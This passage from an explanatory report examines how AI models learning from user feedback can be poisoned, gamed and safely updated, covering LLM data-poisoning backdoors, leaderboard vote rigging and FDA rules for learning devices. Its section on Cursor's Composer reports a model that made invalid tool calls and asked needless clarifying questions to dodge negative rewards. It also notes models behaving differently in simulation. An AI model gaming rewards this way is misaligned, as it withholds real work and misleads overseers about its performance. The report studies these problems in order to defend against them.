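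Suppose an assistant receives a million ratings, of which 2,000 concern a famous phone brand and three concern a local bakery. Fifty added false ratings would be only 0.005% of the total, but they would make up 2% of the phone brand's ratings if aimed at the phone brand, or 94% of the bakery's if aimed at the bakery.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found a similar pattern in ordinary training text. They planted documents that taught a model to write gibberish after a particular phrase. About 250 documents were enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. When the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, the number of false examples again mattered more than their share of the data. Their attacker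 could write the training documents, so the figure of 250 is a poor guide to how many false votes an attack would need. Dilution helps somewhat, since further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar planted response.

Chatbot Arena's rankings are also easier to manipulate where honest votes are scarce. In simulations for *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), it took 3,127 false votes to move the fifth-placed model up four places, but only 381 to move the 129th-placed model up four. The Arena's operators knew of no real attempt at the time.

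A dishonest user also has more influence because few honest users rate anything. At the rate Meta observed, a million messages receive about 1,000 heart reactions. Someone who reacts to 100 of their own messages would add a tenth as many as all other users combined.

### Limiting what one person can change

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, propose a strict cap: adding or removing one voter may change any score by at most L. F liars can then move a score by at most F × L. Neither the mean nor the median meets this condition. If the only person to rate an item is a liar who gives it 100, both come out at 100. One of their alternatives chooses the score z that makes the following as small as possible:

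z² / (2L) + the sum of |z - vote| over all votes

The first term pulls the score towards zero, and each vote pulls against it with the same limited force, however extreme the vote is. With L = 0.1, the liar's vote of 100 moves the score only to 0.1.

The cap limits a small honest group as much as a small dishonest one. If three people who use screen readers all rate a format at 1, and nobody else rates it, its score is 0.3. Ten of them would have to rate it at 1 for its score to reach 1.

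A cap per person also fails if one person can open many accounts. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes how Tournesol, a platform where people compare YouTube videos, limits the influence of such accounts. Users start with trust if their email address comes from an organisation that restricts who can have one, and they can vouch for others. Accounts without trust can still vote, but on each video their combined weight cannot exceed 2 votes plus 10% of the trusted weight. If 30 fully trusted people and 100 unknown accounts publicly rate a video, the unknown accounts share 5 votes, or 0.05 each.

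Tournesol gives a newcomer with a free email address and nobody to vouch for her a twentieth of a vote, even if she is honest. It also halves the weight of private ratings, because outsiders cannot audit them. This most disadvantages people with a good reason to hide their votes, such as those who support a video criticising their government.

Logins, rate limits and puzzles that block bots make false accounts more expensive, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* concedes that a rich attacker could hire people. Software can also look for unusual voting patterns. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), mixing about 20% normal votes in with the rigged ones cut one detector's accuracy to 20% but reduced the rigging's effect by less than 15%. Such detectors may catch honest people with unusual tastes more easily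 than careful liars, who can copy the majority.

### Learning whom to trust

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) estimates each person's reliability from their answers. It multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a trust value α for each person. At a gap of 2, someone with α = 1 picks the better option 88% of the time, someone with α = 0 picks at random, and someone with α = -1 picks the better option only 12% of the time. Training fits the trust values together with the reward model. Someone who lies consistently ends up with a negative α, so the system reverses their answers and learns from them. When some of the feedback was adversarial, this worked better on four simulated robot tasks than methods that judged each comparison separately.

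However, the answers fit equally well if every reward and every trust value is reversed. To choose between the two versions, the method assumes that reliable people outnumber adversarial ones. If most owners want the cup carried low and one sincerely wants it high, the method can't distinguish her from a liar, and the robot would count her votes as support for carrying it low, which is worse for her than having no vote. The method is therefore much safer for questions with a right answer than for matters of taste.

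*Users as Annotators* (2025) tests each user directly instead of comparing users with each other. It shows them answers from two models, one known to be better, and uses their choices to filter or weight their feedback. This helps against careless or malicious users, but someone who honestly prefers the weaker model's plainer style would also lose influence.

### Keeping votes away from facts

A vote is weak evidence of what the assistant knows if the user supplied the content of the answer. The developer can compare each answer with the user's messages and discard the vote when the claim came from the user. Hillel and colleagues did not test any defences, so nobody knows how much of the effect they found this would remove. It would also discard votes from many honest people, because anyone who asks the writing assistant to translate or polish a text has supplied its content. People who write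 in a second language might lose most of their votes. A less strict rule would count such votes as evidence about tone but not about facts.

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) describes a way to make that separation during training. An automatic checker marks each answer in a comparison as factual or not. If both answers have the same mark, training follows the person's preference. If the person preferred a false answer to a factual one, the method reverses the label. Users can still make answers shorter or friendlier by voting, but they cannot train the model to prefer a falsehood that the checker recognises over a factual answer.

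The checker is likely to be least accurate on the rare topics that most need protection. If it wrongly marks a true statement about a small community's history as false, reversing the label trains the model against the statement that community members honestly preferred. When the checker is unsure, discarding the comparison would do less damage than reversing its label.

Before release, a developer can also collect the factual claims in highly rated answers and ask the old and new models plain questions about them. A person then reviews any answer that changed. The test should include both multiple-choice and open questions, because Hillel and colleagues got such different results from the two. Review takes time, and reviewers may reject a true correction because no reference work covers it. Such rejections would mostly affect people who know about little-documented places and events.

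### Training that tolerates some lies

Some defences limit the effect of false comparisons on training, on the assumption that some will get through. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) remove the K comparisons that could do the most harm if someone had reversed them, where K is the largest number of lies the developer expects. The possible harm depends on how different the two answers are, not on which one the person chose, so the developer can calculate it before training without knowing who lied.

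Suppose 10 of 1,000 comparisons have a possible impact of 1.0 and the others 0.1. Ten lies among the high-impact comparisons could shift the average training step by 0.010. If the developer removes those ten comparisons, ten lies among the rest could shift it by only 0.001. But if the ten were honest and pointed in a different direction from the others, removing them might shift the step by as much as 0.011. Trimming therefore works well only when the removed comparisons mostly agree with those that remain, and comparisons from a minority of users often will not. A softer version reduces the weight of high-impact comparisons instead of deleting them. The proofs cover only a simple class of policies, and the tests on more complex ones were small.

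A *certified bound* is a proven limit on the damage that any attacker of a given strength can do. Earlier bounds applied to an attacker who corrupts the data once, before training. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) covers an attacker who watches the model change and adapts each new lie. This attacker is closer to a user whose assistant keeps learning.

The simplest example from Bose and colleagues estimates an average from a stream of reports. If the honest average is 0 and 5% of reports come from liars who always report 10, the estimate settles around 0.5. A penalty on large estimates can halve this to 0.25, but it would also reduce an honest average of 2 to 1. Their method chooses settings such as the strength of this penalty by balancing accuracy on clean data against the certified worst case.

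Bose and colleagues calculated certificates for image classifiers with 1% to 5% false data, and none of the attacks they tried did more damage than the certified limit. They also applied the method to a simple reward model for helpfulness and correctness. All of these models were linear, and the researchers leave deep networks to future work, so no such certificate yet covers a modern assistant. The image certificates limited the average error on ordinary data, but a lie about one bakery could leave that average almost unchanged, so protecting rare topics would require separate certificates.

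### When exaggeration pays

The user who marks down every long answer is harder to stop, because her votes exaggerate a preference she really has. Suppose short answers are worth 2 more to her than long ones, so she would honestly choose them 88% of the time. If she chooses them 98% of the time instead, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a gap of about 4. Changing one vote in ten doubles her apparent preference, and no single vote looks suspicious.

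*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies when users gain from this kind of misreporting. In a case adapted from the paper, a woman who cares only about brevity shares an assistant with a man who cares only about warmth. Style A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while style B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both users are honest, A has a total value of 1.0 and B has 0.75, so the assistant uses A. If she pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and the assistant switches to B. She gains 0.25 and he loses 0.5.

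A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can benefit by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, deliver as little as 1/k of the best possible average benefit to k people. The proof relies on a classic theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either always follow one fixed person or choose only between two fixed options. Both rules remove the reason to lie by ignoring most of what people want. The loss is small when users broadly agree, since one person's favourite then suits nearly everyone. But methods that are not strategyproof can also fail badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a single strategic person can make the result of one existing method almost worthless.

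Their compromise method estimates each user's weights separately, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable weights that still fit the data. Suppose five users' weights on brevity are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. If the last user claims a weight of 100, the mean jumps from 0.4 to about 20, but the median stays at 0.4. Users still have some reason to lie because the estimates are uncertain. The proven limit on a liar's gain halves each time every user gives four times as many comparisons.

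This guarantee assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features, that the assistant can combine those features freely, and that each person's comparisons cover the full range of possible behaviour. Few users would answer enough questions to meet the last condition. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests other approaches, including voting rules that are harder to manipulate and feedback that reveals more than a choice between two answers.

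The median also ignores strong preferences that only a minority holds. If two of five users depend on a layout that works with a screen reader and the other three do not care, the median weight on that layout is zero. An average would give it some weight, but would also let one person shift the result by claiming 100.

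## Testing, releasing and undoing updates

No filter catches every mistaken or exaggerated vote, so some bad lessons will reach training. A developer whose system keeps learning in service has to notice a bad update before most users get it, and be able to reverse it afterwards. The usual procedure has seven steps:

| Step | What the developer does | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Records each reaction with the version that caused it | A few very active users supply most of the data |
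| Filter | Removes private details, unclear reactions and suspected lies | A whole type of failure disappears from the data |
| Train | Updates a copy of the model, not the one in service | The reward rises while the behaviour gets worse |
| Test on fixed tasks | Gives the old and new versions the same tasks | The new version has lost a skill that no task covers |
| Release to a few | Gives the new version to a small random share of users | The group is too small to reveal the harm |
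| Watch | Tracks complaints, finished work and rare serious errors | The average improves while some users suffer |
| Keep or undo | Compares the results with limits chosen in advance | The fault returns after the next round of training |

The developer has to set the limits before the release, because it is easy to explain away a warning once users seem happy, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. Undoing an update requires both restoring the old weights and removing the reactions that caused the fault from the training data. Otherwise, the next round of training will reproduce the fault. The developer should therefore save each version together with its reward model, its stored notes and a list of the data used to train it.

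### A new version every five hours

Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, ran this cycle unusually fast. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that the company could release a new version of its model, Composer, as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collected billions of tokens from people using the current version, turned their reactions into rewards, updated all the model's weights and tested the result. It released the new version if the tests showed no significant drop in performance.

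The speed keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. Suppose users complained that last week's version added too many comments to the code. If the current version has stopped doing this, training on those complaints would keep reducing comments until the model left out useful ones. Jackson and colleagues say that user reactions are a noisy signal even when they are on-policy, so training needs large batches. Older data would make training harder still and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

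A model updated in fast cycles cannot learn much from faults that take time to appear. Composer's users typically react within an hour of a suggested edit. If a bug surfaces three weeks later, the model that introduced it may be about 100 versions old. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as the assistant takes on longer tasks, because users will judge finished work.

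The fixed tests include CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median CursorBench task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks, though its instructions are much shorter. Other tests cover ambiguous requests, interruptions and questions that the model should answer without editing anything. Cursor tests Composer 2 in a frozen copy of the product so that changes elsewhere in the software don't affect the scores.

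Comparing each version only with the previous one can hide a slow decline. If each update lowers the score by half a point and only a one-point drop triggers the alarm, 20 updates can lower the score by 10 points without triggering it. At Cursor's fastest pace, 20 updates would take about four days. For medical devices that use AI, the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends testing each new version against both the last version and the original. The same practice would suit a coding assistant.

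Even with better tasks, a good score on a fixed test is only partial evidence of how a model will behave in someone's editor. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, says that models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behave differently in the simulation.

Cursor also compared versions of Composer 1.5 with real users. The share of the assistant's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. They suggest that the training helped a little, but outsiders can't tell how large or certain the benefit was.

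### Two ways to escape a bad score

Composer also learned two ways to avoid negative rewards without doing better work.

Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a successful edit gets a reward of 1, a failed one gets -1, and the model has a 30% chance of success. A real attempt then gets 0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4 on average, while an invalid call counts as 0 because Cursor discards the example. Training lowers the probability of real attempts, which raises the probability of invalid calls. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

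Composer also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. With the same invented rewards, asking earns 0, which is better than the average reward for editing whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did nothing to discourage asking too many. Without a correction, the model would have edited far less code. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward, but did not publish the new formula. One possible fix is a penalty of 0.2 per question, which would make asking better than editing only when the chance of success is below 40%.

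Both tricks took difficult tasks out of the scoring. A developer can look for similar tricks by tracking how often the system produces errors, asks questions, refuses or ends a task early. The developer also needs to test for opposite faults together. A model that never edits would get a perfect score on a test of whether it avoids unnecessary edits, so it also needs to be tested on clear requests that it should carry out at once.

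### How much real users notice

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users' reactions gives a model more to exploit but also makes cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users trying to finish a job will object, and developers can treat each attempt to cheat as a bug report.

This argument is partly convincing for code, because a program that crashes annoys its user whatever the reward model predicted. But Cursor found the problem with clarifying questions through monitoring, not a wave of complaints. Users may well have found each question reasonable, while only the total across many conversations showed that something was wrong.

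Cursor's two main measures could also have improved while the assistant completed fewer tasks. Suppose it edits code for 70 easy requests and 30 risky ones, and users keep 90% of the easy edits and 50% of the risky ones, or 63 + 15 = 78 of 100. If the assistant asks questions instead of attempting the risky requests, users keep 63 of 70 edits. The share kept rises from 78% to 90%, even though the assistant completes 15 fewer tasks. There is no evidence that this explains Cursor's results, but a published count of finished tasks would help to rule it out.

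The argument is weakest where users can't see the fault, as when simulated customers thanked the assistant for cancellations that had failed. A developer may also keep code with a security hole because the code runs perfectly. Adding more users only adds more approval of such faults, so the watching step needs checks that don't depend on users, such as security scans and expert reviews of randomly chosen work.

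### Testing a version that only one person uses

Cursor can compare versions because many people use each one. Suppose dissatisfied replies make up 10% of the total and an update reduces them to 9.7%, roughly the relative change that Cursor reported. A common rule of thumb for the number of interactions each version needs is

n = 16 × p × (1 - p) / d²

Here p is the starting rate and d is the change to detect. With p = 0.1 and d = 0.003, n is 160,000 interactions per group. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, with a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none. The formula treats interactions as independent, so a real test would need more interactions if some users complain much more often than others.

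Someone who sends the writing assistant 50 messages a day would need more than 17 years to detect a small difference between the two versions. A rise in complaints from 10% to 20% would show up after about 200 messages per version, which would take eight days in total. One user's reactions can therefore reveal a sharp decline, but not a small improvement or a slow decline.

Testing the adaptation method on many users is easier, but the average can hide harm to a minority. Suppose the complaint rate falls from 10% to 9% for 95% of users and rises to 20% for the other 5%. The overall rate falls to 9.55%, so the method appears to be an improvement even though the rate has doubled for the smaller group.

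Blind comparisons get more information from one person. The assistant can occasionally show its user an answer from the adapted model and one from the original, in random order. If she picks the adapted answer in at least 9 of 10 comparisons, the result is unlikely to be luck, since guessing would do as well only about 1% of the time. This test works only for large differences that she can see.

Simulated users can provide thousands of conversations in an hour. They are useful for checking whether an adapter has made the assistant rude, unsafe or unable to follow instructions. But the experiment by Kirk and colleagues showed that they are a poor substitute for asking the user what she likes.

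Fixed bounds reduce the amount of testing. If a system may adjust only six settings within fixed ranges, the developer can test all 64 combinations of the highest and lowest values before anyone uses it. Some faults may appear only between the extremes, so the tests should also include random combinations from within the ranges. An adapter with thousands of weights has too many combinations to test this way, although grouping users at least limits the number of policies. However, people with unusual needs may want settings outside tight bounds.

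A saved earlier version lets the user undo a faulty update that passed the tests. The original model is the safest version to keep, because a recent personalized version may already contain the fault. The user should be able to restore the original with one action and without explaining why.

### Limits that a robot should not learn

A user can rewrite an assistant's bad email, but a robot can injure someone before anyone reacts. Suppose the coffee robot's owner keeps choosing the faster of two paths, always when she is alone in the room. The robot correctly learns that she likes speed, but that preference becomes dangerous when a visiting child, who had no say in it, reaches for the cup. An arm moving twice as fast carries four times the kinetic energy.

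Some limits should therefore be set outside the learning process: the robot's top speed; the force, torque and range of movement of its joints; how quickly force may build up; and how much it must slow down near people. A separate controller checks every command from the policy against these limits. If the policy outputs a speed of 0.8 m/s and the limit near people is 0.5 m/s, the arm moves at 0.5 m/s. The owner may tighten the limits, but neither she nor the training process can loosen them. The emergency stop should also bypass the learned policy.

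The developer also has to record what the arm actually did. If the controller reduces proposed speeds of 0.8 and 1.5 m/s to 0.5 m/s, both produce the same movement and the same reaction from the owner. Training then doesn't teach the policy to propose the slower speed, and the arm may move much too fast if someone later raises the limit for another task. A penalty for proposals above the limit would prevent this.

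Safety can also be part of training. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn after release, describes a humanoid that learned to climb stairs and avoid obstacles without a separate safety filter, because its training kept it within safe limits. This may work for a policy that engineers freeze after training, but when a policy changes every night, a short, fixed set of separate limits is easier to check.

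Limits on force and speed don't make every preference safe. A robot can spill hot coffee on someone while moving slowly, so updates to its behaviour need testing too. Nguyen and colleagues propose four checks before an update and one safeguard around the whole process:

1. Restrict how much a single update can change.
2. Test the update in a simulator or a learned model of the world.
3. Confirm that it has not weakened any skill that safety depends on.
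4. Check that the robot's goals still match what its operator and user want.
5. Let people pause learning, restore a good version and protect certain parts from change.

They know of no humanoid that enforces the third check. The second becomes less reliable as joints wear and the real robot drifts away from its simulated copy. Physical tests are slow, and a small number of successes doesn't rule out a high failure rate. In one experiment in the survey, a humanoid crossed a narrow beam 20 times without failing. The 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is still about 14%, and lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 attempts without a failure.

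### What US rules mean for an exoskeleton that learns

Powered exoskeletons are an example of how the law treats these risks. The US rule, 21 CFR 890.3480, as published in the Federal Register (2015), covers powered prescription devices worn over paralysed or weakened legs for medical purposes. It puts them in Class II, the middle of three risk classes, and requires a company to submit each new device to the FDA before selling it. The rule would not cover an exoskeleton that helps healthy people hike.

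The risks in the rule include falls, pressure sores, changes in blood pressure and unintended movement. A company must verify its software and analyse its hazards, test commands and safeguards under worst-case conditions, and check any manual override. Clinical tests must reflect the supervision, terrain and obstacles that users will meet. The company must also train the clinician, the user and a companion to operate the device safely.

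None of these requirements mentions learning, but several are awkward to apply to a device that learns. For example, the instructions have to explain every available program, which is difficult if each wearer's program develops differently. Comfort ratings from healthy volunteers, who supplied most of the exoskeleton results described earlier, would not be enough to meet the clinical requirement. These ratings also may not reflect safety, because a wearer may prefer a long step that makes a fall more likely.

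How the rule applies probably depends on what the device learns. If the software only chooses a step length from a range the company has already tested, the choice resembles an ordinary adjustment. If a wearer's reactions keep changing the weights of the network that controls the legs, the device may no longer be the one the FDA reviewed, and a significant change normally requires a new submission.

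Companies can avoid repeated submissions by using an optional *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes the changes a company intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry, and FDA reviews it along with the device. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that under the August 2025 version of the guidance, changes covered by the plan need no new application.

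In its 2024 guidance, the FDA distinguished changes made to every device from local changes, which may depend on an individual patient. It asked companies to state what would justify a local change and how often updates would happen. In the FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), agency staff confirmed that update plans can cover devices that learn continuously. They suggested setting limits on automatic updates and advised companies to discuss such plans with the agency early.

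A plan for a learning exoskeleton might let it vary step length between 10 and 16 cm, changing it by no more than 1 cm per session, and require it to return to the clinician's setting after a stumble. The FDA could then judge the limits and the learning procedure, since nobody can test each wearer's final policy in advance. Learning to climb stairs would fall outside this plan and would probably need a new submission.

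European law gives developers another reason to prevent learning from changing a robot's safety functions. According to a European Parliament summary, safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning need assessment by an independent body. However, the European Union's Machinery Regulation excludes many household appliances, and it isn't obvious whether a coffee robot would count as one. Nguyen and colleagues add that safety standards are generally written for robots whose behaviour is fixed, and that it is unclear who is responsible when a change the robot made to itself causes harm.

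### Consent and deletion

A user may be happy for the writing assistant to remember that she likes short answers but not for her emails to train a model that everyone uses. She should therefore be able to consent to memory, personal adaptation and shared training separately, with shared training off until she turns it on. If she refuses, she should still be able to use the product. This matters most for someone who can't walk without an exoskeleton, who can hardly choose freely if the only alternative to constant learning is having no device. The company should offer a version that doesn't learn.

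Other people's data are harder to handle. The assistant reads messages from clients who never consented, and the robot's camera records visitors. A developer can reduce the problem by training on a short summary, such as "the owner moved the arm 20 cm away from the laptop", and discarding the recording.

Deletion is simple when a user's data stay in one place. The developer erases her notes, her adapter, her reward model and the logs used to make them. If her reactions have trained a shared model, their effect remains in its weights even after the developer erases the logs. The sure way to remove that effect is to return to a version from before her data arrived and retrain without them. With a release every five hours, the developer would have to go back 144 versions if a user withdrew after 30 days.

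As a compromise, a developer can divide users into 100 groups, train a separate adapter on each group's data and combine the adapters. A deletion request then requires retraining only one adapter, but each adapter learns from a hundredth of the data. A developer could also collect deletion requests and retrain once a month, provided it tells users how long their data will continue to affect the system. Keeping personal reactions out of the shared model avoids the problem, but other users then lose any benefit from them.

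The saved versions that let a developer undo an update also preserve what the model learned from people who have since left. The developer can delete these versions after a set period and keep only the original, which contains no user's reactions, for longer. A medical device company must also keep records of its changes. It should design these records to show which version ran and how it performed without storing any patient's recordings indefinitely.

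### Showing users what the system has learned

A user can't object to a learned behavior she doesn't know about, so the system should show her each behavior it has learned, which reactions it learned from, when it learned it and whether it affects anyone else. For example, an entry might read "Keeps emails under 100 words. Learned from six edits in May. Affects only you." She should be able to correct, switch off or delete any of these behaviors.

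The list should include the assistant's guesses about the user as well as her stated wishes. An assistant that has inferred she is lonely or easily persuaded could use this to win her approval, and she is unlikely to find out from its answers.

An adapter's weights don't translate into sentences like these, and a model may describe its own adapter wrongly, so it is safer to show what the adapter does. The assistant can answer a few familiar requests with and without it, and the robot can draw its old and new paths on a picture of the desk, with the distance from the laptop marked. If the owner sees that three hurried pushes have moved the path 60 cm from the laptop and into the doorway, she can correct it before the robot carries another cup.
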